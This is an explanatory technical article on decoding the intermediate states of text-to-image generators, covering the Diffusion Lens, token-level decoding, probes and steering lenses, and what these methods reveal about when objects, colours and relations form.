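# Decoding the intermediate states of image generators into pictures and answers

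## How image generators work and where they can be read

Text-to-image generators are neural networks, usually several joined in a chain, that turn a written prompt into a picture. Nearly all of them build the picture through a long series of intermediate states, which are arrays of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at them. Decoding a state means turning it into a picture or into a written answer to a question like "what colour is the dog?". Researchers do this to find out when an object, a colour or a count becomes fixed during generation. Knowing this can help them work out, for example, why a colour ends up on the wrong object, or whether an operator could stop the generation of an unsafe picture early.

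The two main families of image generator are diffusion models and autoregressive models. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in steps; *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes them as the dominant approach to text-to-image generation. Autoregressive models assemble a picture from discrete pieces, much as a language model assembles a sentence from words. The example prompt for both is "a red dog and a white cat". A generator can get both animals and both colours right but still pair them wrongly, for example by drawing a white dog and a red cat.

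### The prompt in a diffusion model

The text encoder processes the prompt first. It is a language model that splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a vector. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, written $h_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "dog" can include information from "red" beside it. The last layer's vectors pass to the rest of the system. The text encoder runs once per prompt, before image generation begins.

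The model forms the picture in a latent, a compressed array that represents the pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained two networks, one that shrinks an image by a chosen factor along each side and one that restores it. With a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 array. When the model generates an image from text, it uses only the second of these networks, the decoder.

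Generation begins with a latent of pure random noise. The denoiser takes in the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the text vectors, and outputs an estimate of the noise. A sampling rule removes part of that noise, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the same network, with the same weights, for the next step. To train the denoiser, Rombach and colleagues added known noise $\epsilon$ to the latents of real images and minimised the squared error of the estimate:

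$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser and $\tau(y)$ is the text encoder's output for the prompt $y$. The formula contains no term for objects, colours or the order in which they should appear. Any such order is a by-product of training, so researchers have to measure it.

Text steers the denoiser through cross-attention, in which image patches draw information from the text vectors:

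$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image patches, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors; $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. For each patch, the softmax turns the matches between its query and the keys into weights that sum to one, and the patch receives the sum of the values multiplied by those weights. A patch where the dog is forming should draw heavily on the token "dog". If patches of the cat also draw on "red", the cat may come out reddish. After the last step, the decoder converts the latent into pixels in a single pass.

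The denoiser in that 2021 design is a U-Net, a mainly convolutional network, and the text vectors that enter it stay the same at every step. According to *TIDE* (2026), most current leading models instead use the multimodal diffusion transformer, or MM-DiT, introduced with Stable Diffusion 3. An MM-DiT block joins text tokens and image patches into one sequence and applies attention across it, so information also flows from the image back into the text. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) stresses that, unlike in U-Net models, the text vectors therefore change from block to block within every denoising step. A study that reads only the text encoder of an MM-DiT system misses much of what happens to the text.

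An image generator produces so many hidden states that any study has to select which ones to read. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 24 blocks, for 28 steps. They put the usual number of image patches in modern high-resolution models at around 1,024. With that many patches, one picture involves close to 690,000 hidden states for the patches alone. They read three blocks (8, 14 and 20) at three steps (6, 13 and 21).

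### The prompt as a sequence of image tokens

An autoregressive generator needs the picture as a sequence of discrete symbols. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*. An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, and a quantiser replaces each vector with the index of its nearest entry in a learned codebook. A decoder looks up each index in the codebook and turns the resulting grid of vectors back into pixels. Their codebook has 4,096 entries, and their grid is 16 times smaller than the image along each side, so a 256 × 256 image becomes a 16 × 16 grid of 256 image tokens.

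The older way to generate such a grid is raster order: left to right, top to bottom, one token after another. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it,

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

with the prompt as an additional condition on every factor. In this formula $t$ counts tokens, not denoising steps. Suppose the dog stands on the left and the cat on the right. Each row of the grid then holds some dog tokens followed by some cat tokens, and the two animals grow downwards together. If the cat lies below the dog instead, the dog is complete before the first cat token appears.

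Tian and colleagues object that this order is artificial. The encoder computes the grid from the whole image, so tokens depend on each other in both directions, but the model conditions each token only on the ones before it. While the generator is still producing the wall above the cat, we cannot tell from the tokens so far how much of the cat is already present in the hidden states.

Their alternative, next-scale prediction, goes from a coarse grid to a fine one. The unit is now a whole map of tokens $r_k$ at one resolution:

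$$p(r_1, \dots, r_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(r_k \mid r_1, \dots, r_{k-1})$$

The first map is 1 × 1, a single token for the entire image, and the last has the full resolution. The model predicts all tokens within a map in parallel. *Learning to Expand Images for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025) gives ten as a typical number of scales for a 256 × 256 image, compared with 256 successive predictions for the same grid in raster order. Tian and colleagues conditioned their model on object classes, so it could not use the sentence about the dog and the cat as a prompt. Later models such as Infinity accept a full prompt. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that every map then depends on the text as well as on the coarser maps.

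The maps are residual. The tokeniser encodes a coarse version of the image, subtracts it, and encodes what is left at the next scale. The fifth map alone therefore gives only a correction, and seeing the picture at the fifth scale requires enlarging the first five maps to full size and adding them up. The first map has only one code, enlarged over the whole grid, so it can set an overall tone but cannot put red on the left and white on the right. A picture decoded at that point will not show the pairing of colours and animals, whatever the network's hidden states contain.

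### What a unified model adds

A unified model both understands and generates text and images. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) sorts these models into diffusion-based ones, autoregressive ones such as Chameleon and Janus-Pro, and hybrids such as Transfusion and BAGEL that combine the two. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes two hybrid designs, a serial one in Qwen-Image, where a language model feeds a diffusion model, and a parallel one in BAGEL, where separate parameters for understanding and generation are connected through attention. For reading states, the serial design is close to an ordinary text encoder plus denoiser.

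In a model like Janus-Pro, the same transformer processes the prompt and then produces the image tokens, so there is no separate text encoder whose layers one could count. Because text and images share one system, a hidden state from text processing can be fed into the model's own image generator. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) does this with its V-Lens.

Published labels for a model's architecture are not always reliable. Jiang and colleagues treat HunyuanImage-3.0 as a next-scale model, whereas *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* lists HunyuanImage among the hybrids of autoregression and diffusion. The correct description determines whether there are scales or denoising steps to read, so anyone planning a study should check the model's code first.

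### Four axes along which content can form

It is common to read that a generator settles layout early and detail late. "Early" can refer to at least four different things.

| Axis | What it counts | When it runs | A question about the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-encoder layer | Depth in the language model that processes the prompt | Once, before generation | Does the vector at "dog" already carry "red"? |
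| Denoising step | Full passes of the denoiser | From pure noise to finished latent | Does the predicted picture contain a red animal yet? |
| Denoiser block | Depth within a single pass | Again from the first block at every step | At which block do the patches of the dog carry its colour? |
| Position or scale in the image-token sequence | Tokens or maps produced so far | From the first token or map to the last | Do the tokens so far depict any part of the cat? |

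Suppose a study finds that the pairing of "red" with "dog" becomes readable at layer 8 of a 12-layer text encoder. In normal use, the denoiser receives only the output of layer 12, and it receives all of it at the first step, when the latent is still noise. The red fur might become visible at the third step or the twentieth, so the layer 8 result doesn't show when the pairing appears in the image. In *Lenses*, a teaching page on these methods, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) make the related complaint that the Diffusion Lens, which turns text-encoder layers into pictures, leaves the layers of the diffusion model itself unexamined.

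Steps and blocks are easy to confuse because both belong to the denoiser. Each step passes only the latent to the next step, which starts again at the first block and recomputes all the hidden states. Block 20 at step 6 is therefore deeper in the network than block 8 at step 13 but earlier in time. If a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) recovers the dog's position from block 20 at step 6, that doesn't show whether block 8 would have been enough at the same step, or whether the position was already available at step 2.

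Position in a raster sequence is different again. If the first cat token is number 180 of 256, that mostly means the cat is low in the frame. Autoregressive transformers also have layers, so both depth and position need to be stated. For next-scale models, Jiang and colleagues use three coordinates: layer, scale and position within the map. The axes may still be correlated in some models. For example, a colour pairing that emerges late in the text encoder might also appear late in denoising, but establishing this would require measuring both axes in the same model.

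### The logit lens, and why pictures need something else

The idea behind many of the decoding methods comes from language models. A transformer language model builds up its prediction of the next word by adding an update at each layer, and at the end a fixed matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies that last conversion too soon. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*,

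$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U,$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling of the vector and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the word scores. The remaining layers drop out. The result is the prediction the model would make if computation stopped at layer $\ell$.

This works only if the intermediate state is in roughly the format that the output matrix takes, and often it is not. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned correction for each layer, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, trained to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gets answers in sentences instead of word scores. It copies the hidden state into a different prompt, for example in place of X in "Tell me facts about X", and the model continues the text.

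None of this carries over directly to an image generator. In a diffusion system, the text encoder passes its output to the denoiser and produces no word scores. To see what one of the encoder's layers holds, one has to run the entire denoising process on that layer's output. This takes dozens of passes through a large network instead of a single matrix multiplication, and the result depends on the starting noise. The denoiser has an output layer, but it produces an estimate of noise. To view that estimate, one has to use it to calculate the clean-image estimate, which is the finished latent that the denoiser predicts at that step, and then use the decoder to turn that latent into pixels.

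An autoregressive generator comes closest to a language model, since its final output is also a set of scores over a vocabulary. The formula above would run on it without modification, but it would return a ranking of codebook entries. A person can't tell from seeing entry 2,071 ranked first at layer 10 whether it has anything to do with dogs. The image decoder has to process the entries together with the rest of the grid to produce a viewable picture.

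### First readable layer or step

Most of the results in this field take the form "property P appears at layer (or step) N". A usable definition has to say who or what is doing the reading. Let $R$ be a reader, meaning the whole procedure that takes a hidden state or latent and returns a picture, a label or an answer. For a property $a$ and a required success rate $\rho$, the first readable layer is

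$$\ell^{*}(R, a, \rho) = \min\{\ell : R \text{ recovers } a \text{ from layer } \ell \text{ in at least a share } \rho \text{ of cases}\}.$$

The first readable step is defined the same way, with steps in place of layers. Pictures and free-form answers also need a judge, a person or model that decides whether the output shows the property. A more lenient judge will make $\ell^*$ earlier, as will a better reader. The rate $\rho$ should be well above what the reader could reach by guessing, since guessing that a dog is brown or a sky is blue will often be right.

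How early a property can be read from hidden states depends heavily on the method used to read them. On the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave sensible ones from the same hidden states at earlier layers. In image generation, Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the denoiser's hidden states. At step 6, it was right far more often than a vision-language model given the picture decoded from the same step. Using only decoded pictures would have led to many properties being placed at later steps.

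A more powerful reader is not always better, though. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the computation after the copying step can add information, so a fluent answer may include information that the hidden state did not contain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a probe may have low accuracy because the property is absent or because the probe is too simple to extract it. They also distinguish information a reader can recover from information the model goes on to use, which requires interventions to establish.

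The minimum in the definition can also mislead. If a property is readable at layer 5, unreadable at layer 7 and readable again at layer 10, $\ell^*$ is still 5. Publishing the full curve of success rate against depth or time is safer, as is comparing two values of $\ell^*$ only when they were measured with the same reader, judge and required rate.

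## Turning text-encoder layers into pictures

*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) turns the layers of a text encoder into pictures by giving the output of an intermediate layer to the image generator that the encoder normally feeds. Much of what is known about when objects, colours and relations become readable inside a text encoder comes from the paper's experiments. These used two older generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results carry over unchanged to current ones.

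### How the Diffusion Lens works

For one prompt and one layer $\ell$, the procedure is:

1. Run the text encoder on the prompt, padded to its usual length, and keep the hidden states of all tokens after layer $\ell$, padding included.
2. Apply the encoder's own final layer normalisation to them.
3. Pass the result to the diffusion model in place of the normal text vectors.
4. Generate an image in the usual way, with every weight unchanged.

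In symbols,

$$I_\ell = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $h_\ell$ now stands for the hidden states of the whole token sequence, $\mathrm{ln}_f$ is the final layer normalisation and $\mathrm{Diff}$ is the complete generation process. If $\ell$ is the last layer, the result is the ordinary picture for that prompt.

The normalisation matters because the denoiser has only received vectors that passed through it. Raw intermediate states have a different scale and spread, and when Toker and colleagues skipped this step, the images were meaningless. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, measured the mismatch on 100 prompts. Layer normalisation reduced the Wasserstein distance between intermediate and final states, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie,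 from 0.20 to 0.05. Forcing the mean and standard deviation of the intermediate states to match those of the final ones reduced it to 0.03 but also flattened the differences between tokens, so the closest statistical match may not be the best input. The final normalisation also doesn't work well in every model. In the unified models of *The Elephant in the Question*, it revealed the unnamed object in only 11% of test questions, compared with 25% for an unchanged copy of the state and 33% for the V-Lens.

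The tuned lens for language models trains a map from each layer to the last one. Toker and colleagues decided against this because a learned projection may add information that the layer itself doesn't hold. Without it, however, some information may stay hidden. If layer 8 already links "red" to "dog" in a format that the normalisation can't convert, the picture will not show the link, and the link will seem to form later than it does. Information can also seem to appear too early, since image generators fill in whatever the text vectors leave open.

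Whether to keep the padding depends on the system. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested this by replacing either the prompt tokens or the padding with "clean" padding, made by encoding only padding tokens. In Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, whose developers froze the text encoder while training the image generator, the encoded padding held almost no information about the prompt. In two systems whose developers trained both together, images generated from the padding alone still matched the prompt fairly well. Keeping the padding is the safer default, because it preserves the input length the denoiser expects and any information the padding carries.

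### The 2024 experiments

Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a 24-layer CLIP encoder, trained to match captions with images. DeepFloyd uses T5-XXL, a 25-layer encoder trained only on text. Toker and colleagues decoded every fourth layer with four random seeds, which gave six layers per prompt for Stable Diffusion and seven for DeepFloyd. Something reported as appearing "at layer 16" may therefore have first appeared at any layer from 13 to 16.

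They built most prompts from templates and the object names in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. These prompts described single objects ("a dog"), coloured objects ("a red dog"), pairs of coloured objects ("a red dog and a white cat") and pairs joined by "in" or "on" ("a cat in a box"). For the coloured pairs, judges answered six questions about every image: whether each object was there, whether each colour was there, and whether each object had its own colour. Asking these questions separately let them tell a missing colour from a misplaced one.

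Across all experiments, the judges answered about 66,560 questions. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, answered 37% of them and ten human annotators answered the rest. Toker and colleagues told the annotators to lean towards "yes" when an image could be interpreted as the question asked. Agreement between annotators was modest on some questions. For whether one of two objects was present, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.48. The researchers attribute this to early layers in which the two objects blend into each other. Because human answers on the coloured pairs varied so much, the researchers added 40 prompts judged by GPT-4V to the 40 judged by people.

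The main results cover only prompts for which all the last-layer pictures were correct, so they describe how successful pictures form.

### Objects first, pairings and relations last

In DeepFloyd, the depth at which a correct picture appeared rose with the complexity of the prompt.

| Prompt type | When correct pictures emerge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object | Layers 4 to 16 | "A cow" is complete by layer 8 |
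| One coloured object | Layers 16 to 20 | "A yellow dolphin" forms at layer 16 |
| Two coloured objects | Layers 20 to 24 | "A pink snail and an orange donut" is right only at layer 24 |
| Two objects with "in" or "on" | Objects early, relation late | "A cake on a cloud" is right only at the final layer |

These ranges describe where the share of correct pictures climbs, not first readable layers at a fixed success rate.

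Part of the delay for pairs arises because both objects must have the right colour at once. If each object has a 70% chance of appearing in its own colour at some layer, independently of the other, both will be right in only 49% of pictures. The curve for pairs will therefore lag behind the curve for single objects even if the encoder processes each phrase at the same depth in both cases.

The separate questions give better evidence that colours are paired with objects later. In DeepFloyd, both colours often appeared before both objects did, and one of the objects typically appeared between layers 4 and 12, though not always in its own colour. For a prompt asking for a raccoon and a blue rocket, intermediate layers gave pictures with a raccoon, a rocket, some blue and some pink, but the rocket became blue only at the final layer.

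Relations followed the same pattern. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud and layer 20 gave a cake with clouds for frosting. Both pictures relate the cake and the cloud in a way that makes some sense, but neither puts the cake on a cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts", in which the concepts are present without clear relations between them. This is a fair description of the pictures, but it may not be true of the hidden states, because an early layer may already encode a relation in an unfamiliar form that the denoiser can't use.

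In Stable Diffusion, the order was reversed, and both objects tended to appear before both colours. So there is no general rule about whether colour or shape comes first in a text encoder. The two systems differ in encoder, training data and denoiser, and the experiment can't show which of these accounts for the reversal.

### Word order and syntax

If objects appear one after another, their order could follow the order of the words or the grammar of the sentence. Both give the same order for "a cat in a box", since "cat" comes first and "box" depends on it grammatically. In "a kitchen table", "kitchen" comes first but depends on "table", so the two orders differ.

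Toker and colleagues parsed 63,000 COCO captions, kept those with two nouns where one depended on the other, and sampled 40 captions for each noun order. They then recorded which noun became visible at an earlier layer. In the table, the head noun is the one the other depends on. In the remaining cases, both nouns appeared at the same layer.

| Encoder | Head noun's place in the sentence | First noun visible earlier | Second noun visible earlier |
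|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (DeepFloyd) | First | 50.8% | 33.9% |
| T5 (DeepFloyd) | Second | 35.5% | 51.6% |
| CLIP (Stable Diffusion) | First | 58.4% | 23.8% |
| CLIP (Stable Diffusion) | Second | 54.9% | 27.9% |

With T5, the head noun tends to appear first regardless of its position in the caption, while with CLIP, the noun that comes first in the caption tends to appear first regardless of its role. The T5 result is weaker. Its gaps between the two columns are 16 to 17 percentage points, compared with 27 to 35 for CLIP, and the standard error of the gap is about 14 points if each caption counts as one observation regardless of how many seeds it has.

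Toker and colleagues suggest that the training objective may explain the contrast, since T5 learned to model language and CLIP learned to match captions with pictures. The direction of attention could also explain it. Each token in CLIP's text encoder can draw only on the tokens before it, whereas tokens in T5's can draw on both sides. CLIP's left-to-right flow could favour the first noun even if both encoders learned the same things about grammar. Testing this would require encoders that differ only in training objective or only in attention direction.

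One object can also displace another. In 11.9% of cases in DeepFloyd, the second object to appear replaced the first at a later layer. In the examples Toker and colleagues show, the lost object returns near the top layer. Looking only at the first readable layer is misleading in such cases.

### Finding where a failed picture went wrong

For most prompt types, 10% to 25% of final pictures failed to match the prompt, and the rate was higher for two coloured objects. Toker and colleagues checked the earlier layers of these failures. For simple prompts (relations and single coloured objects), about 80% of the failures had a correct picture at some earlier layer. The share was lower for two coloured objects and very low for famous people and unfamiliar animals.

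The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that the encoder had the right answer and then lost it, because each failed picture gets several more chances. Stable Diffusion has five decoded layers before the last. If each had an independent 25% chance of giving a correct picture, at least one would be correct 76% of the time. A useful control would be to redraw the last layer with one fresh seed for each earlier layer and see how often at least one of those pictures is right. Without it, we can't say how much of the 80% comes from information that later layers discarded and how much comes from chance.

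The method can distinguish between failures that look alike in the final picture. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", the final picture had at least one object in the wrong colour, but intermediate layers gave a green cat and a blue rocket in separate pictures. The system could draw each phrase but failed to combine them. For "a black bird and a green bear", the final picture was also wrong, but the bear was black at every layer. Toker and colleagues suspect that "black bear" is a common phrase in the training data, so the word "black" anywhere in the prompt tends to make the bear black.

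To see how common each pattern is, they took two-colour prompts for which at least 75% of the final pictures failed, which reduces the role of luck. In 40% of DeepFloyd's failures and 70% of Stable Diffusion's, they found no sign of at least one object in earlier layers, as with the green bear. In the rest, each object had its own colour at some point, as with the cat and the rocket.

The bear example doesn't show whether the text encoder or the denoiser causes the error. The same denoiser draws every layer, so if it had a strong tendency to make bears black, it would produce the same row of pictures even if the text encoder had represented a green bear correctly. Prompting with "a green bear" alone is a sensible first check. If that works, the denoiser can draw one, and the interference comes from the rest of the prompt. Locating the interference more precisely requires looking at single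 words.

### Decoding one token at a time

The Diffusion Lens passes on all tokens together, so it can't show which token holds what. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, decode chosen tokens by blanking out the others. For a set $S$ of token positions, the input to the diffusion model becomes

$$\tilde{t}_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ p_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

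where $h_i$ is the token's vector after the encoder has processed the full prompt and $p_i$ is clean padding, made in the same way as in *Padding Tone*. They apply this only to the encoder's final output, so it shows where information sits among the tokens and not at what depth it arrived. Combining the mask with the Diffusion Lens at middle layers would show both, at the cost of one more image for every layer, token and seed.

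The main tests used FLUX-schnell, which has a T5 encoder, and 1,053 prompts with five images each. A vision-language model judged whether a picture drawn from a single token showed the whole word or expression the token belonged to. In 89% of cases, at least one token was enough. Among items made of several tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the item alone. For example, T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" is enough to produce the bridge.

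Those tokens were also mostly dispensable. On 339 prompts, masking them left about 98% of the correct images correct and cut the failure rate from 16.5% to 13%. Someone probing a text encoder can therefore miss the token that matters by averaging over a word's tokens or picking one by habit.

Kaplan and colleagues next tested whether one item in a prompt carries information about another. They drew each item twice, once from its vectors in the full prompt and once after encoding it alone. If a second item from the prompt appeared only in the first picture, they counted that as information flowing between the two. This happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or about 11%. In "a green dog", the token "dog" held no visual information about green, so a generator that draws a green dog must get the colour from other tokens and assign it to the animal during denoising.

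When information does flow between items, it can cause one to be misread. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" gives a billiard table, and in a prompt about a zebra beside a bus station, FLUX draws a zebra crossing. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 such prompts, selected because a generator had misread them. In 93% of cases, the picture drawn from the item alone already showed the wrong meaning, which places the error in the text encoder. Replacing the item's vectors with vectors from a short phrase without the misleading context reduced misreadings from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev. This is stronger evidence than a decoded picture because changing the vectors also changed the generated image.

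When no single token could produce an item, the item was usually also missing from the picture drawn from all its tokens (88% of cases). Kaplan and colleagues used the Patchscopes method to have T5's own text decoder describe the encodings of these missing items. The description was accurate in 67% of cases; for "tuba", it mentioned a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece. For most missing items, the encoder seems to have represented the concept and the denoiser failed to draw it. Some of the descriptions may partly reflect the text decoder's own knowledge, but the result is a clear warning against assuming that an object missing from a decoded picture is also missing from the encoding.

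The method works less well with CLIP. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses a CLIP encoder, 55% of items had no token that could produce them. Much of the prompt's meaning is in the token that marks the end of the text. Images drawn from that token alone matched the prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the full prompt. Masking everything except "dog" therefore removes the most informative vector in the sequence, so we learn little about the word from a meaningless picture.

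### Do the 2024 results hold for current generators?

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a full repetition of the layer-by-layer experiment on a current generator. Several newer findings suggest that a repetition would give different results, or at least results that need a different interpretation.

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, removed context from the encoder's output. They replaced each word's vector with an average of that word's vectors from unrelated sentences where it appeared in the same position. The averaged vector keeps the word's meaning and position but no information about its neighbours. They then had a vision-language model compare images generated from the averaged vectors with images from the normal ones, for Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein.

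For most models and prompt collections, the stripped vectors did at least as well as the normal ones in at least 65% of comparisons. The normal vectors did at least as well as the stripped ones in 70% to 90%, so context still helps somewhat. It helps most with written text inside the picture, where the stripped vectors did at least as well in only 24% to 37% of cases, and with very long prompts, where they did so in 41.5% to 57.0%. But these generators often got colours, counts and positions right from word meanings and word order alone, so the denoiser must have computed much of the structure itself.

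Older U-Net generators, by contrast, rarely matched their normal performance with the same stripped vectors. Stable Diffusion 2.1 did so in 0.2% of cases and SDXL in 4%. CLIP may be part of the reason, because its end-of-text token loses its summary of the prompt when context is removed. The type of denoiser also matters. On a synthetic test with the same frozen T5 encoder, a transformer denoiser reached 67.56% and a U-Net 26.27%.

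How to interpret a decoded picture therefore depends on the image generator. Stable Diffusion 2.1 relies on context from the encoder, so if colour and object are paired only in late layers, the delay plausibly reflects how the encoder works. If the Diffusion Lens showed a red dog and a white cat at layer 4 of Stable Diffusion 3's encoder, the denoiser might have paired them from word order. The first readable layer would then be earlier, even though the encoder had done no pairing at that depth. Drawing stripped vectors alongside every layer would be a good control, since any pairing that appears in both sets of pictures doesn't need the encoder's context. Spingarn and colleagues did not test DeepFloyd, the source of the most detailed 2024 results.

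The closest reuse of the lens on a newer model is by Won and colleagues, who wanted better pictures for prompts that contradict how a famous thing looks, such as an octagonal Earth or a knitted Mona Lisa. They take the hidden states after the encoder's first layer, apply the final layer normalisation and add them to the normal text vectors with a weight of 0.2 during the early denoising steps. A vision-language model's average confidence that the image showed the prompt rose from 0.625 to 0.707 in Stable Diffusion 3.0 and from 0.596 to 0.621 in Stable Diffusion 2.1. States from early layers worked better than states from later ones.

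This fits the 2024 finding that a failed picture can have a correct one at an earlier layer. Won and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Each layer is a function of the one before, so by the data processing inequality the final states $c_f$ can't hold more information about the prompt $Y$ than intermediate states $c_h$ do:

$$I(Y; c_h) \geq I(Y; c_f)$$

The inequality is correct, but it holds for any such encoder and doesn't show that anything was lost, or that a denoiser could use what an early layer retains. Those claims have to be tested on the generated pictures, where the evidence is mixed. When Won and colleagues replaced the normal vectors with first-layer ones for the early steps, which amounts to using the Diffusion Lens for part of the run, scores rose in some categories and fell in others. Early-layer vectors seem to work better when they are added to the normal ones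 than when they replace them.

Repeating the original experiment on a current system requires some decisions that Toker and colleagues did not face. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders of different depths and also receives a pooled vector that summarises the prompt. Won and colleagues left the pooled vector at its final-layer value. In a lens experiment, that would let final-layer information into every picture, so the pooled vector should come from the same layer as the rest or be blank.

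Generators that use a large language model as text encoder raise a further problem, because many of them no longer use only its last layer. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a system that, like FLUX.2, joins hidden states from several layers into one input, which leaves no single slot for decoding a chosen layer such as layer 8. Filling every slot with that layer would give the denoiser an input unlike anything from its training. If only one slot were changed at a time, the content of the picture could still come from the others. *GRAN-TED* (2025) reports that normalising all layers and averaging them gives stronger conditioning than any single layer. For a generator built that way, it may be more natural to decode an average of the first few layers than one layer alone.

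The last layer isn't necessarily the best in these encoders either. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that layer 15 of the language model Mistral-7B worked better for image generation than its last layer, though no single Mistral layer matched the last layer of T5. *DiT-Air* (2025) found that layers 28 and 42 of a 56-layer language model gave more balanced results than the final layer, though the final layer still did well on a benchmark of object and attribute prompts. Both papers suggest that the last layers specialise in the language model's own training task. If so, the steady improvement towards the last layer that Toker and colleagues saw in T5 would be a poor guide to what happens in a chat model's layers.

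### Parts of an image encoder

Some generators take an image as input instead of text and redraw it from an image encoder's output, so the same lens can be applied to that encoder. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, did this with Kandinsky 2.2, whose CLIP image encoder has 48 layers, each with 16 attention heads (parallel units that move information between positions). Decoded pictures began to resemble the input only around layer 30, which is much deeper, relative to the encoder's total depth, than where single objects appeared in DeepFloyd's text encoder.

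The plain lens failed on single heads, most of which gave similar pictures that had little to do with the input. A head's output is only one small addition to the running sum that makes up the hidden state, so it is probably nothing like the vectors the diffusion model normally receives.

Their Diffusion Steering Lens exaggerates the head's contribution and blocks its side effects. It uses two runs of the encoder, one on the real image and one on random noise. If $x$ is the head's output for the image and $x^*$ its output for the noise, the method continues the noise run with

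$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*)$$

and $\alpha = 100$. Every later head and feed-forward unit keeps the output it had in the noise run. The change can therefore reach the end of the encoder only directly, without other components reacting to it, and the diffusion model draws the result. Values of $\alpha$ below about 10 gave noisy pictures.

Takatsuki and colleagues checked the pictures by removing heads from the encoder. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the encoder's output more than removing other heads, although removing some heads with very similar pictures made little difference, perhaps because other heads compensated. They also pasted an object, such as a flower, onto a photograph and had a vision-language model pick out the heads whose pictures showed that object. Removing those heads moved the encoder's output back towards its output for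 the original photograph. This worked better than removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads, and nearly as well as removing heads chosen by their measured effect.

The study used only eight photographs. Because of the hundredfold exaggeration, a vivid picture shows what kind of content a head adds but not how much. Takatsuki and colleagues also acknowledge that the steering may change the content and that the diffusion model can introduce artefacts. The method is useful for finding candidate heads, which the experimenter can then switch off to measure their effect. Nothing in the procedure is specific to images, so it could in principle separate the heads of a text encoder too, for example to find which of them carry information from "red" to "dog".

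## How a concept's rarity changes the depth at which it appears

Toker and colleagues also used the Diffusion Lens to test whether a text encoder needs more layers for an uncommon animal, such as the dik-dik (a small antelope), than for a common one, such as the kangaroo. The uncommon animals appeared in later layers, but it is unclear whether rarity caused the delay, because uncommon animals also differ from common ones in other ways.

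### Common and uncommon animals

Toker and colleagues classed an animal as common if its Wikipedia page averaged at least 1,500 views a day between October 2022 and October 2023, and as uncommon if it averaged fewer than 800. The 20 common animals include the kangaroo, beagle, owl and narwhal, and the 27 uncommon ones include the tarsier, gerenuk, spoonbill and blue morpho. The researchers chose animals because generators can draw many uncommon species correctly, which is not true of uncommon objects or celebrities.

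Page views are only a proxy for how often an animal appeared in a model's training data, so Toker and colleagues also compared how often the names occur in LAION2B-en, a collection of captioned web images that many developers use to train image generators. The names of common animals occurred more often than those of rare ones, at a 95% confidence level on a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of two groups.

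Judges said whether each picture showed the animal in the prompt. Human annotators had reference photographs for the uncommon species. In DeepFloyd, whose text encoder is T5, common animals appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while correct pictures of uncommon animals came mostly from the top layers.

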